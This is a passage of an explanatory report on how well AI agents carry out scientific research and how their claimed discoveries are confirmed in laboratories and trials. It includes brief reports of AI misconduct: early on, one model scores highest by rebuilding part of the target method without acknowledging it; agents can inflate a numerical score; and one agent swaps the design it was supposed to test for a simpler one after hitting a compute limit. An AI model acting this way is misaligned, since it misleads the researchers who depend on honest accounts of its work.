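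Newer models did better, partly because they probably knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

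Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no single score to improve. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the AI model, and additional money for experiments.

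The reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had handled all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault without help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck. A year earlier, Zhu, Xie and colleagues had argued in *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability* (2025) that AI systems could produce ideas but not carry out the work needed to test them. They cited a test of replicating AI papers in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.8 per cent on getting the code to run.

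Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents' main weakness was now judgement. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the same faults, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000.

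Trehan and Chopra found similar behaviour in an earlier case study, which used older models in four attempts to produce a paper. Three failed. In one, the agent had completed only 1 per cent of a training run when it hit a computing limit, so it replaced the design it was supposed to test with a simpler one. A successful run of the simpler design would have provided little evidence about the original idea.

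The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and saw nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have appeared since both studies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities AI research depends on were also getting harder to measure.

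The two studies illustrate a trade-off. Epoch AI's numerical score showed how far the agents fell short, but the agents could also inflate it. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in their experiments, which had no such score, but experts took days to review each paper, so they could study only two papers.

### Wei's rule

The ease of checking also affects which abilities AI systems acquire. The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a rule about this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). It says that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

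- People agree on what counts as a good solution.
- Each check is fast.
- A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
- The result of a check closely reflects the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions by quality, instead of only passing or failing them.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to high marks. If this takes a million attempts, checking them costs $1,000 at a tenth of a cent each, but $100 million if each check is a $100 laboratory test. Each batch of laboratory results may also take weeks to arrive. Noisy checks also hurt training because they sometimes reward bad answers.

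People can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. A programming exercise is easy to mark once someone has written good tests for it, and a question about biological data is easy to mark once a laboratory has established the answer. This makes more tasks available for training, but only those with questions that someone has already answered or knows how to test.

GPT-5.6 Sol's record fits the rule. The model helped Zhou find a counterexample to Connes's conjecture, but achieved only 15 per cent of SDPO's gain on Epoch AI's test. This is weak evidence because one task may have been harder than the other, and because Zhou worked with the model while Epoch AI had it work alone.

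In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) counted papers listed on arXiv, where researchers share work before journals publish it. Between January and August 2026, mathematics had 47,127 entries, 33.5 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. Entries in physics rose by 16.5 per cent, and those in experimental nuclear physics by only 2.6 per cent.

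Other fields were growing too, so Nee and colleagues used a weighted mix of fields that had matched mathematics' growth until the end of 2025 to estimate how many mathematics papers to expect after that. The actual number was 11.9 per cent higher. When they applied the same method to 14 other fields, none departed as sharply from its expected path. The timing suggests that AI was responsible, but the comparison cannot prove it. It also cannot show that checkability was the reason, because another possible reason is that mathematicians need no laboratory to follow up an AI's idea. The figures count all papers, correct or not.

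Wei's rule describes what is easy to train, but an ability learned on one task can also carry over to another. A model that learns to notice its own mistakes in mathematics and programming may become better at analysing an experiment. Training could also use AI judges in place of experiments. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviewers rejected nearly all the agents' drafts, as the human experts did. But both papers were bad, so nobody could tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

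Judging new theories is harder still, because the available measurements can count against a theory that is largely right. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* gives the example of William Prout, who suggested in 1815 that the atomic weights of all the elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's weight was measured at about 35.5, and more careful measurements gave 35.46. Prout's followers blamed impurities, but no chemical process could remove them. Almost a century passed before scientists realised that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. Until then, a training process that rewarded agreement with the measurements would have taught a model to reject Prout's idea.

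## What has it taken to confirm AI discoveries in the laboratory?

Laboratories and hospitals have now tested enough AI proposals to show what confirmation involves. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, writes that experiments have confirmed findings from several systems, but that evidence for the full cycle, in which a system revises its hypothesis after each experiment, is still often anecdotal. Each biomedical test is slow and costly, and gives only part of the answer. The testing behind a claim ranges from a few months of work on a virus's RNA to nearly six years of drug development that ended with tests in 71 patients.

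### Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic asked its agents to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Constantin, one agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. In about 950 sessions, the agents searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. They found about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

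One report described what Anthropic named array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. Biologists already knew the enzyme, which occurs in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The agent's contribution was to notice that the enzyme's gene lies beside both an array of 3 to 21 copies of a DNA unit about 200 letters long and a gene for a partner protein. It wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye", then counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

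The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the DNA between the repeats holds guides that direct an enzyme to matching DNA. But ART has none of the cas genes that normally accompany a CRISPR array.

The laboratory work took longer than the 21.5-hour search, but at most a few months, since Anthropic formed the research group in spring 2026 and announced the result in September. The scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from a *Staphylococcus* phage, these made up as much as 8 per cent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. That abundance suggests the array has a use, but does not show what it is. Yoon and colleagues had not shown that the enzyme was active, or that it worked on these RNAs. When Anthropic last updated its announcement, on 28 October, it still described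 the function as unknown.

Some biologists objected to calling this a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports on a widely shared post arguing that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly later endorsed the post.

The history of CRISPR supports the objection. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987. In 2005 three groups saw that the sequences between the repeats matched viral DNA, which suggested an immune system. An experiment published in 2007 confirmed this by showing that bacteria became resistant to a virus after gaining a matching sequence. Biologists therefore knew about the pattern for twenty years before they established its function, and the gene-editing tool came five years later.

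Noticing the pattern still has some value, because an agent that spots oddities can point biologists to places worth studying. Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary search programs find only features that someone has specified in advance. To learn what ART does, biologists might disable the enzyme's gene in a phage and see how infection changes, or purify the enzyme and see whether it makes DNA from the array's RNAs. Neither experiment would be enough alone, because the first could show that the enzyme matters without showing why, and the second could show an activity that plays no part in a real infection.

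It is also unclear how much of the work Claude did alone. Anthropic stressed in its announcement that its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) notes that, according to the technical report, the agents ran the search without human intervention, but people directed the later analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

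### The Copenhagen priority claim

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already found the system, and told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding". His team had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons" but had published nothing about them. The team had also been sharing its research with Claude, as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had used that research to train later models.

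Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot prove that it did. Recul reports that he thinks it more likely that the search drew on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

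Accounts differ on what Mestre knew and when. *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reports that Mestre says he described the system in 2022. Bot Mutiny reports that he first came across the enzymes that year, and quotes him as saying his team had known about the repeats for more than a year. Anthropic presented the repeats as the new part, so a record of the enzymes alone would not establish priority. Outsiders cannot compare the two findings until his team publishes its evidence.

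The dispute casts little doubt on whether the repeats exist, since anyone with the DNA sequence can count them. If Mestre's team found them independently, that strengthens the case that they are worth studying but weakens the case that the find was beyond human experts. Yoon and colleagues have evidence that Claude recognised the repeats in the data. The session transcripts show it reading the DNA, and Yoon's team identified signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences. This makes it less likely that Claude merely recalled the array, but earlier knowledge could still have led it to look there.

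### Google's Co-Scientist and liver fibrosis

In February 2025 Google announced Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents built on its Gemini models. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and the system ranks them through a tournament of paired comparisons. The ranking is based only on the AI's assessments, so laboratories had to test the hypotheses.

Gary Peltz of Stanford University used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. It suggested three types of drug that affect how cells switch genes on and off, and Peltz chose two other drugs himself. His team tested all five on organoids, tiny clumps of human liver cells, after adding a protein that triggers scarring. Organoids take weeks to grow, which is still much faster than a study in animals. Two of Co-Scientist's three suggestions reduced the scarring without obvious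 harm to the cells, and neither of Peltz's did.

The comparison with Peltz is weak evidence about whether Peltz or Co-Scientist chooses drugs better. If exactly two of the five drugs worked and Co-Scientist had picked its three at random, it would have picked both 30 per cent of the time.

The suggestions may also have been less original than they seemed. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* that researchers already knew these drugs could counter fibrosis. Originality matters for judging Co-Scientist, though a patient would benefit just as much from a neglected old idea.

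One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, which US regulators approved in 2006 for a rare lymphoma. Doctors therefore know a good deal about its side effects, but people with fibrosis might need to take it for years and may be less willing than cancer patients to tolerate those effects. Organoids also lack a normal blood supply and most of the immune system, both of which affect how scars form in a real liver.

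### The superbug hypothesis

José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London gave Co-Scientist a question they had already answered. They study stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria, sometimes carrying genes that make infections harder to treat. These stretches travel inside particles built partly from phage components. Most phages infect only a narrow range of bacteria, so it was puzzling that the same DNA turned up in several species.

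The team had found that the DNA codes for its own protective shell, which can join to tails from different phages. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so a new tail lets the DNA enter a new host. Co-Scientist produced five hypotheses in two days and ranked essentially this explanation first.

Penadés could confirm the match immediately only because his laboratory had already done the experiments, in a project that lasted about a decade. If Co-Scientist had proposed the hypothesis first, the team would still have needed to show that shells and tails from different sources join together and that the resulting particles deliver DNA to new species. Starting with a good hypothesis might have saved years of false starts, but comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the project's ten years doesn't show how many.

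Keeping the answer unpublished made this a better test than asking about a result the model might have read, but it wasn't a complete safeguard. *New Scientist* reported that the team had given Co-Scientist one of their own papers, from 2023, which described how this DNA steals phage tails to spread. Penadés said that all the pieces had been published and that the system had put them together. Combining them was useful reasoning, but a smaller step than working out the mechanism from scratch.

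Penadés said that the other four hypotheses all made sense and that his team had begun work on one it had never considered. There were no finished experiments to check that idea against, which is the more usual situation.

### Protein binders

A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Engineers have historically needed months to design one from scratch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Anthropic had Claude design binders for 15 targets. In one version of the test, it gave Claude 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of combined computing time on specialised chips. Claude chose where on each target the binder should attach, ran existing design programs and selected the most promising results. Two of the targets came from recent competitions, so that Claude could not rely on successful designs in its training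 data or online. Two outside laboratories tested the proteins and found binders for 14 of the 15 targets.

In a typical binding test, a laboratory fixes the target to a sensor, washes a candidate over it and measures how much sticks. The result is a dissociation constant, K_d, which is lower for tighter binders. If c is the concentration of the binder, and there is plenty of it, the fraction of target molecules it occupies is

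occupied fraction = c / (c + K_d)

At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, a binder with a K_d of 1 nanomolar occupies 91 per cent of its targets and one with a K_d of 100 nanomolar occupies only 9 per cent, yet both might count as hits. Comparing hit rates, such as Claude's 40 per cent and the human entrants' 3.7 per cent on the protein RBX1, is therefore fair only if the laboratories used similar tests and the same threshold.

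Designers can produce far more candidates than they can test, so they rank them by computer. Overath and colleagues examined how well this works in a 2025 meta-analysis of 3,766 designed proteins that laboratories had tested against 15 targets. Only 11.6 per cent had bound. The best single score, ipSAE, is based on a structure-prediction program's confidence estimates for how two proteins fit together. It improved average precision, a measure of how well a ranking puts real binders near the top, by a factor of 1.4 over a commonly used alternative. Claude relied mainly on the same kind of score to rank its designs. A high score doesn't guarantee strong binding, because the predicted fit can be wrong and proteins that fit together as predicted may still bind weakly.

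Higher hit rates reduce the laboratory work. If each design had an independent 11.6 per cent chance of binding, a laboratory would need to test 25 designs for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one binder. At 40 per cent, it would need to test only six. In practice the chances are not independent, because some targets are much harder than others and one flaw can spoil every design for a target.

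A binding test doesn't show whether the protein does anything useful. It may attach to the wrong part of the target and fail to block it, stick to other proteins as well, or provoke the patient's immune system. The tests confirm that Claude's designs bind their targets, which is what Anthropic asked for, but any medicine based on them would be years away.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. The company made and tested fewer than 80 molecules, and went from the target to a candidate drug in about 18 months. It tested the candidate in cells and animals before running a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers.

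The first results in patients appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, nearly six years after the project began. In this phase 2a trial, a small study meant mainly to test safety, doctors randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Side effects occurred in 12 of the 17 patients on placebo and 15 of the 18 on the highest single dose, 60 milligrams once a day. Some patients stopped the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

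The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after filling their lungs:

| Group | Patients | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 ml | +10.9 to +185.9 ml |
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 ml | −116.1 to +75.6 ml |

The difference of about 119 ml would be impressive if it were real and lasted, since untreated patients often lose around 200 ml a year. But both intervals are wide, and a rough calculation from them gives an interval of about −10 to +250 ml for the difference, so the result is just compatible with no benefit. The 60-milligram group also did best of the three treated groups, and picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the effect, as it does with a high-scoring catalyst.

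Another drug for the same disease, ziritaxestat, shows why a larger trial is necessary. In a 12-week study of 23 patients, those who took it gained an average of 8 ml of lung capacity while those on placebo lost 87 ml, a difference similar to rentosertib's. The manufacturer then ran two large trials with about 1,300 patients in total. In 2021 it stopped both early, and the drug had not slowed the loss of lung capacity.

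A convincing trial of rentosertib would probably need at least several hundred patients and last about a year. It would have to show that the drug slows the decline in lung capacity, including in people who already take the standard medicines, and that doctors can manage the risk to the liver. Ideally it would also show fewer hospital admissions and deaths, since these matter more to patients than a breathing test. Even a clear success would not show that the drug is better than one chemists could have developed without AI.

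### The A-Lab and its disputed materials

An experiment can also produce good data that people or machines misread. In November 2023 Gerbrand Ceder and his colleagues at Berkeley reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted. Computer calculations had predicted that the target compounds would be stable. In 17 days the laboratory tried more than 350 recipes, heating mixtures of powders and using X-rays to find out what had formed.

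Atoms in a crystal form regular layers that reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, so each crystal produces a characteristic pattern of peaks. To identify a powder, a chemist proposes a structure, calculates the pattern it should produce and adjusts the structure to fit the measured pattern. The A-Lab used software to do this. But similar structures can have almost identical patterns, and a powder often contains several substances whose peaks overlap.

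The most common problem in the A-Lab's work was distinguishing ordered compounds from disordered ones. Calculations may predict a new compound in which two metals occupy separate, regularly alternating positions. If the metals are instead scattered at random over those positions, the material may be an alloy or mixture that chemists have known for decades. The two versions share many diffraction peaks, but the ordered one should have a few more, which are often weak. If these are missing, the new compound probably did not form.

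In early 2024 Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and their colleagues reviewed 43 of the A-Lab's products and concluded that none was new. They judged that about two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. They attributed the errors to both the automated analysis of the X-ray data and the original calculations, which had ignored disorder.

Ceder acknowledged that a person could have analysed the data better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. *Nature* later published a correction. The amended paper counts 36 successes out of 57 targets and no longer has "novel" in its title. The robots had made and measured the powders as reported, so the mistake would have been hard to find without the raw X-ray patterns, which the team had published.

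*Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (2025) describes a similar problem in biology. Researchers had trained an AI model to predict enzymes' functions from their sequences and applied it to about 450 poorly understood proteins from the bacterium *E. coli*. They tested three of the predictions in test tubes, and all three appeared to be right.

The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard recognised that the model had wrongly predicted that a protein called YciO did the same job as another, TsaC. She knew from earlier work that *E. coli* cannot survive without TsaC even when it has YciO, so YciO could not be doing that job in the cell. YciO did show the activity in the test tube, but it was around 10,000 times weaker than TsaC's. She and her colleagues then found that 135 of the model's predictions were already in a public database, and that another 148 assigned the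 same specific functions to implausibly many proteins.

A test on ART's enzyme could mislead in the same way. If the enzyme made a little DNA in a test tube, biologists would still need to find out whether it does so during an infection, and whether that matters for the virus.

### From cells to patients

Medical researchers test an idea in a series of increasingly realistic settings. A good result in each setting establishes something definite, but the idea can still fail in other ways.

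| Level | What a good result establishes | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules | The candidate attaches to its target or drives a reaction | It may not get into cells, or may act on other molecules too |
| Cells | It changes those cells at that dose | The body may break it down first, or it may harm other organs |
| Animals | It works in a living body with a similar disease | The human disease may have a different cause |
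| Patients, small trial | Most people tolerate it for a short time | The apparent benefit may be luck, and rare harms may not appear |
| Patients, large trial | It helps patients like those in the trial, on average | It may work less well in other patients or harm some after years of use |

Success at one level is often weak evidence of success at the next, because most candidates don't work and even a fairly accurate test will pass many that don't. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidates would help patients. A test in cells passes 9 of these, along with 20 per cent of the other 990. That leaves 207 candidates, of which only 4 per cent would help. Suppose a test in animals then passes 8 of the 9 good candidates and 30 per cent of the rest. About 67 remain, and 12 per cent of them would help. That is far more than the original 1 per cent, but any particular survivor will probably still fail.

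This calculation assumes that the animal test's errors are independent of the cell test's, but tests often share errors. Researchers commonly scar the lungs of mice by injuring them with the drug bleomycin. A candidate that calms the inflammation after an injury may do well in both injured cells and injured mice, but do nothing for people whose lungs have been scarring slowly for years. If 60 per cent of the useless candidates that passed the cell test also passed the animal test, only 6 per cent of the candidates that passed both would help patients.

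In 2024, Ineichen and colleagues examined 367 treatments that had been tested in animals. Half reached some kind of human study, but only 5 per cent won regulatory approval. When a treatment had been studied in both animals and people, positive results in animals agreed with positive results in people 86 per cent of the time. The gap between 86 per cent and 5 per cent suggests that early human studies, like animal studies, are too easy to pass, though companies also abandon some drugs for lack of money.

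Phase 2 is the hardest stage of human trials to pass, because it is usually the first real test of whether a drug works in people who have the disease. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, found that between 2011 and 2020 about 52 per cent of the drugs that entered phase 1 passed it, compared with 29 per cent for phase 2 and 58 per cent for phase 3. Regulators eventually approved about 8 per cent of the drugs that entered phase 1.

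So far, AI may have helped more with the earlier steps. Jayatunga and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1 trials, well above the usual rate, but that only about 40 per cent had succeeded in phase 2, an estimate based on very few molecules. This would make sense if AI had become good at designing molecules that the body absorbs and tolerates but only slightly better at identifying what causes a disease.

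Before any trial begins, genetic evidence from people can help researchers choose drugs that are more likely to succeed. Some people are born with a genetic variant that makes a protein less active. If they get a disease less often, a drug that blocks the protein may have a similar effect. Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs with this kind of genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to approval as those without it.

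## How could one show that a system is better than the experts?

To show that a system is better than the experts, researchers have to compare the two on the same task, give both a fair chance and count failures as well as successes. A laboratory test of one of the system's ideas can show only that the idea was right. The fastest way to make the comparison is to ask qualified people to rate what each side proposes. A slower way is to carry out the proposals and see which ones work. A team at Stanford University did both with the same research ideas. The AI's ideas were rated higher than the experts', but that lead disappeared when the ideas were carried out.

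### The same ideas before and after testing

In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers who study how computers process language and asked each for one idea for a better way of prompting language models (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*). A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas on the same topics. Another AI model then rewrote all the ideas in one style so that the wording would not reveal who had written them.

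A panel of 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing which ideas came from the AI. On a ten-point scale, they rated the AI's ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the experts' ideas 4.84. The overall scores were 4.85 and 4.68, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves and compared which ideas each half rated best and worst, the halves agreed 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at a large AI conference agreed 72 per cent of the time.

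In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 other researchers carry out one idea each. They let participants choose a topic but assigned the ideas at random, giving 19 people an expert's idea and 24 one of the AI's. Participants could change details of the experiments but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours each on the work and wrote it up as a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who again did not know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

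| Average score out of 10 | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly further than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. They also ended lower, but with only 43 ideas this final difference could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that the first reviewers overestimated the AI's ideas, but weak evidence that the experts' ideas were better.

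Chance in which ideas were selected probably explains part of the fall. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the 49 in the first study averaged 5.48, so this group might have scored lower on any second rating. But the drop to 4.13 is much too large for that to be the main reason.

The reviews suggest another reason. People who read only a proposal often assumed that the method would work, and one was enthusiastic only "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether it had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that hardly anyone had mentioned before. Six of the AI's proposals included human evaluation of the results, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores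 of the AI's ideas still fell significantly further than the experts'.

All the ideas concerned prompting, and the model that produced them is now very old. Newer models may well propose ideas that do better when tested. The final scores were also ratings, although they took experimental results into account. Still, scores before and after the work were mostly only weakly related, so a panel's enthusiasm for untested ideas is weak evidence of which will succeed.

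### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can misjudge even work they have just done. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this in a randomised trial in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task.

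The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time a task took by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was available (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent longer). Outside experts were also wrong. Economists had predicted a cut of 39 per cent, and specialists in machine learning had predicted 38 per cent.

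The programmers recorded these times themselves, so they knew roughly how long each task had taken, but they could not observe how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Claims about AI scientists include similar estimates. Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* mentions collaborators who judged that one run of a system called Kosmos was worth about six months of their own research. METR's trial is a reason to treat such figures with caution, even when they come from experts describing their own field.

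A trial with 16 people cannot show what AI does for programmers in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* assumed that the effect varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, repeated trials could plausibly find that programmers take anywhere from 55 per cent less time with AI to 193 per cent more.

AI tools also improved, and in August 2025 METR began a larger trial, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trusted the method. Ten programmers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

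The true benefit was probably larger. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers told METR (2026) that they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and these were probably the ones where AI helped most. Others refused to take part, which METR attributed partly to its cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. One participant finished none of the tasks for which the coin toss had ruled out AI. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

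In November METR tried a design in which nobody had to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants each spent eight hours making the same program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because this design compares one model with another, it cannot show how either compares with an expert working alone.

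Speed is also only a proxy for useful work. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI let them do tasks three times as fast. METR also asked them in three different ways how much AI raised the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found in records from 718 companies that programmers with AI produced more code, but the companies' output of software rose by less, partly because colleagues took longer to review the code and asked for more changes.

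### When forecasts are informative

Experts can predict the result of a test much better than these cases suggest. In 2018 Colin Camerer and his colleagues repeated 21 social-science experiments that *Nature* and *Science* had published. Beforehand, other researchers had bet on which results would hold up. Their bets implied that 63 per cent would, and 13 of the 21, or 62 per cent, did. They were also mostly right about which ones would.

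AI models have outdone experts at a similar task. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from 200 recent summaries of neuroscience papers. Each question presents a real summary beside a version with a different result, and the task is to pick the real one. The 171 neuroscientists tested were right 63.4 per cent of the time. The figure was 66.2 per cent when Luo and colleagues counted only answers from people whose self-rated knowledge of the topic was in the top fifth. Language models averaged 81.4 per cent. The version to which a model gave the higher probability counted as its choice. Both people and models were right more often when they were more confident.

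Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the papers during training. The models' accuracy dropped sharply when they received only the sentences that differed, without the background and methods, so they were not merely spotting awkward edits. It is less clear what the models had learned. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on scientific text with its order reversed also did very well on BrainBench. This suggests that the score reflects a general ability to find patterns, which may be quite unlike a scientist's understanding. That would not make the predictions less accurate, but choosing between two given results is much easier than thinking of an experiment worth doing.

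Newer models can also forecast experiments in their own field. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 proposed changes to machine-learning programs and asked five models how each change would affect the program's score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82 per cent of the time about whether the score would rise or fall. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they shared about half of their variation with the real outcomes.

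Bansal and colleagues use a simple statistical model to show what this is worth. If someone runs only the idea with the best forecast, the expected gain, as a fraction of the gain from the truly best idea, is

√R² = √0.49 = 0.7

with both gains measured from the average idea. A researcher who could afford one experiment would therefore get about 70 per cent of the possible benefit by following Opus 5.5's forecast. The figure may be lower in ordinary research. Bansal and colleagues had requested that half of the changes make the program worse, and those may be easier to recognise than well-meant ideas that fail.

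These forecasts concern a definite result that somebody can soon check, so one can compare a sample of a person's or model's forecasts with the results before relying on their judgement. Reviewers of a research proposal, by contrast, have to imagine the whole project and usually never learn whether they were right. However, a good forecasting record on ordinary ideas may not carry over to ideas that no expert would have had.

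### How many tests would a comparison need?

Suppose an organiser wants to compare hit rates by testing candidates from a system and from experts. If the true hit rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of candidates to test from each side is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, using a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate. The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent and 0.84 from the 80 per cent.

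If experts succeed with 10 per cent of their candidates and the system with 20 per cent, the square bracket is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and the squared difference is 0.01, so n is 196. If the system succeeds with only 12 per cent, n rises to about 3,834, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of tests, and here the difference falls from 10 percentage points to 2. The table shows how long the tests for both sides would take in total.

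| | 10% against 20% | 10% against 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in total | 392 | 7,668 |
| One-week assays, one after another | 7.5 years | 147 years |
| One-week assays, all at once | 1 week | 1 week |
| Three-year trials, one after another | 1,176 years | 23,004 years |
| Three-year trials, all at once | 3 years | 3 years |

Running tests in parallel solves the problem for many assays. A standard laboratory plate has 96 wells, so 392 small tests would fit on five plates and 7,668 on 80. But if each clinical trial cost $10 million and enrolled 300 patients, 392 trials would cost nearly $4 billion and need about 118,000 patients. Running 7,668 trials would cost about $77 billion and need about 2.3 million patients.

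Even with unlimited money, the result would take three years, and the developer would have replaced the system by then. The blog Planned Obsolescence argues more generally that AI changes much faster than scientists can establish facts about it. If the test is whether drugs help patients, an organiser could realistically detect only a very large advantage, or would have to use an earlier measure, such as whether the drugs work in cells.

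Large advantages are much easier to detect. For hit rates of 40 and 3.7 per cent, like those reported for Claude and human entrants on the protein RBX1, the formula gives a requirement of 17 candidates from each side, though it is only approximate for samples this small. The liver fibrosis experiment tested three drugs from Co-Scientist and two from Gary Peltz, too few to show which of the two chose better.

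The formula also assumes that each candidate succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that each side designs ten proteins for each of its own targets, and that the outcomes for one target have a correlation of 0.2 because some targets are harder than others. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying n by

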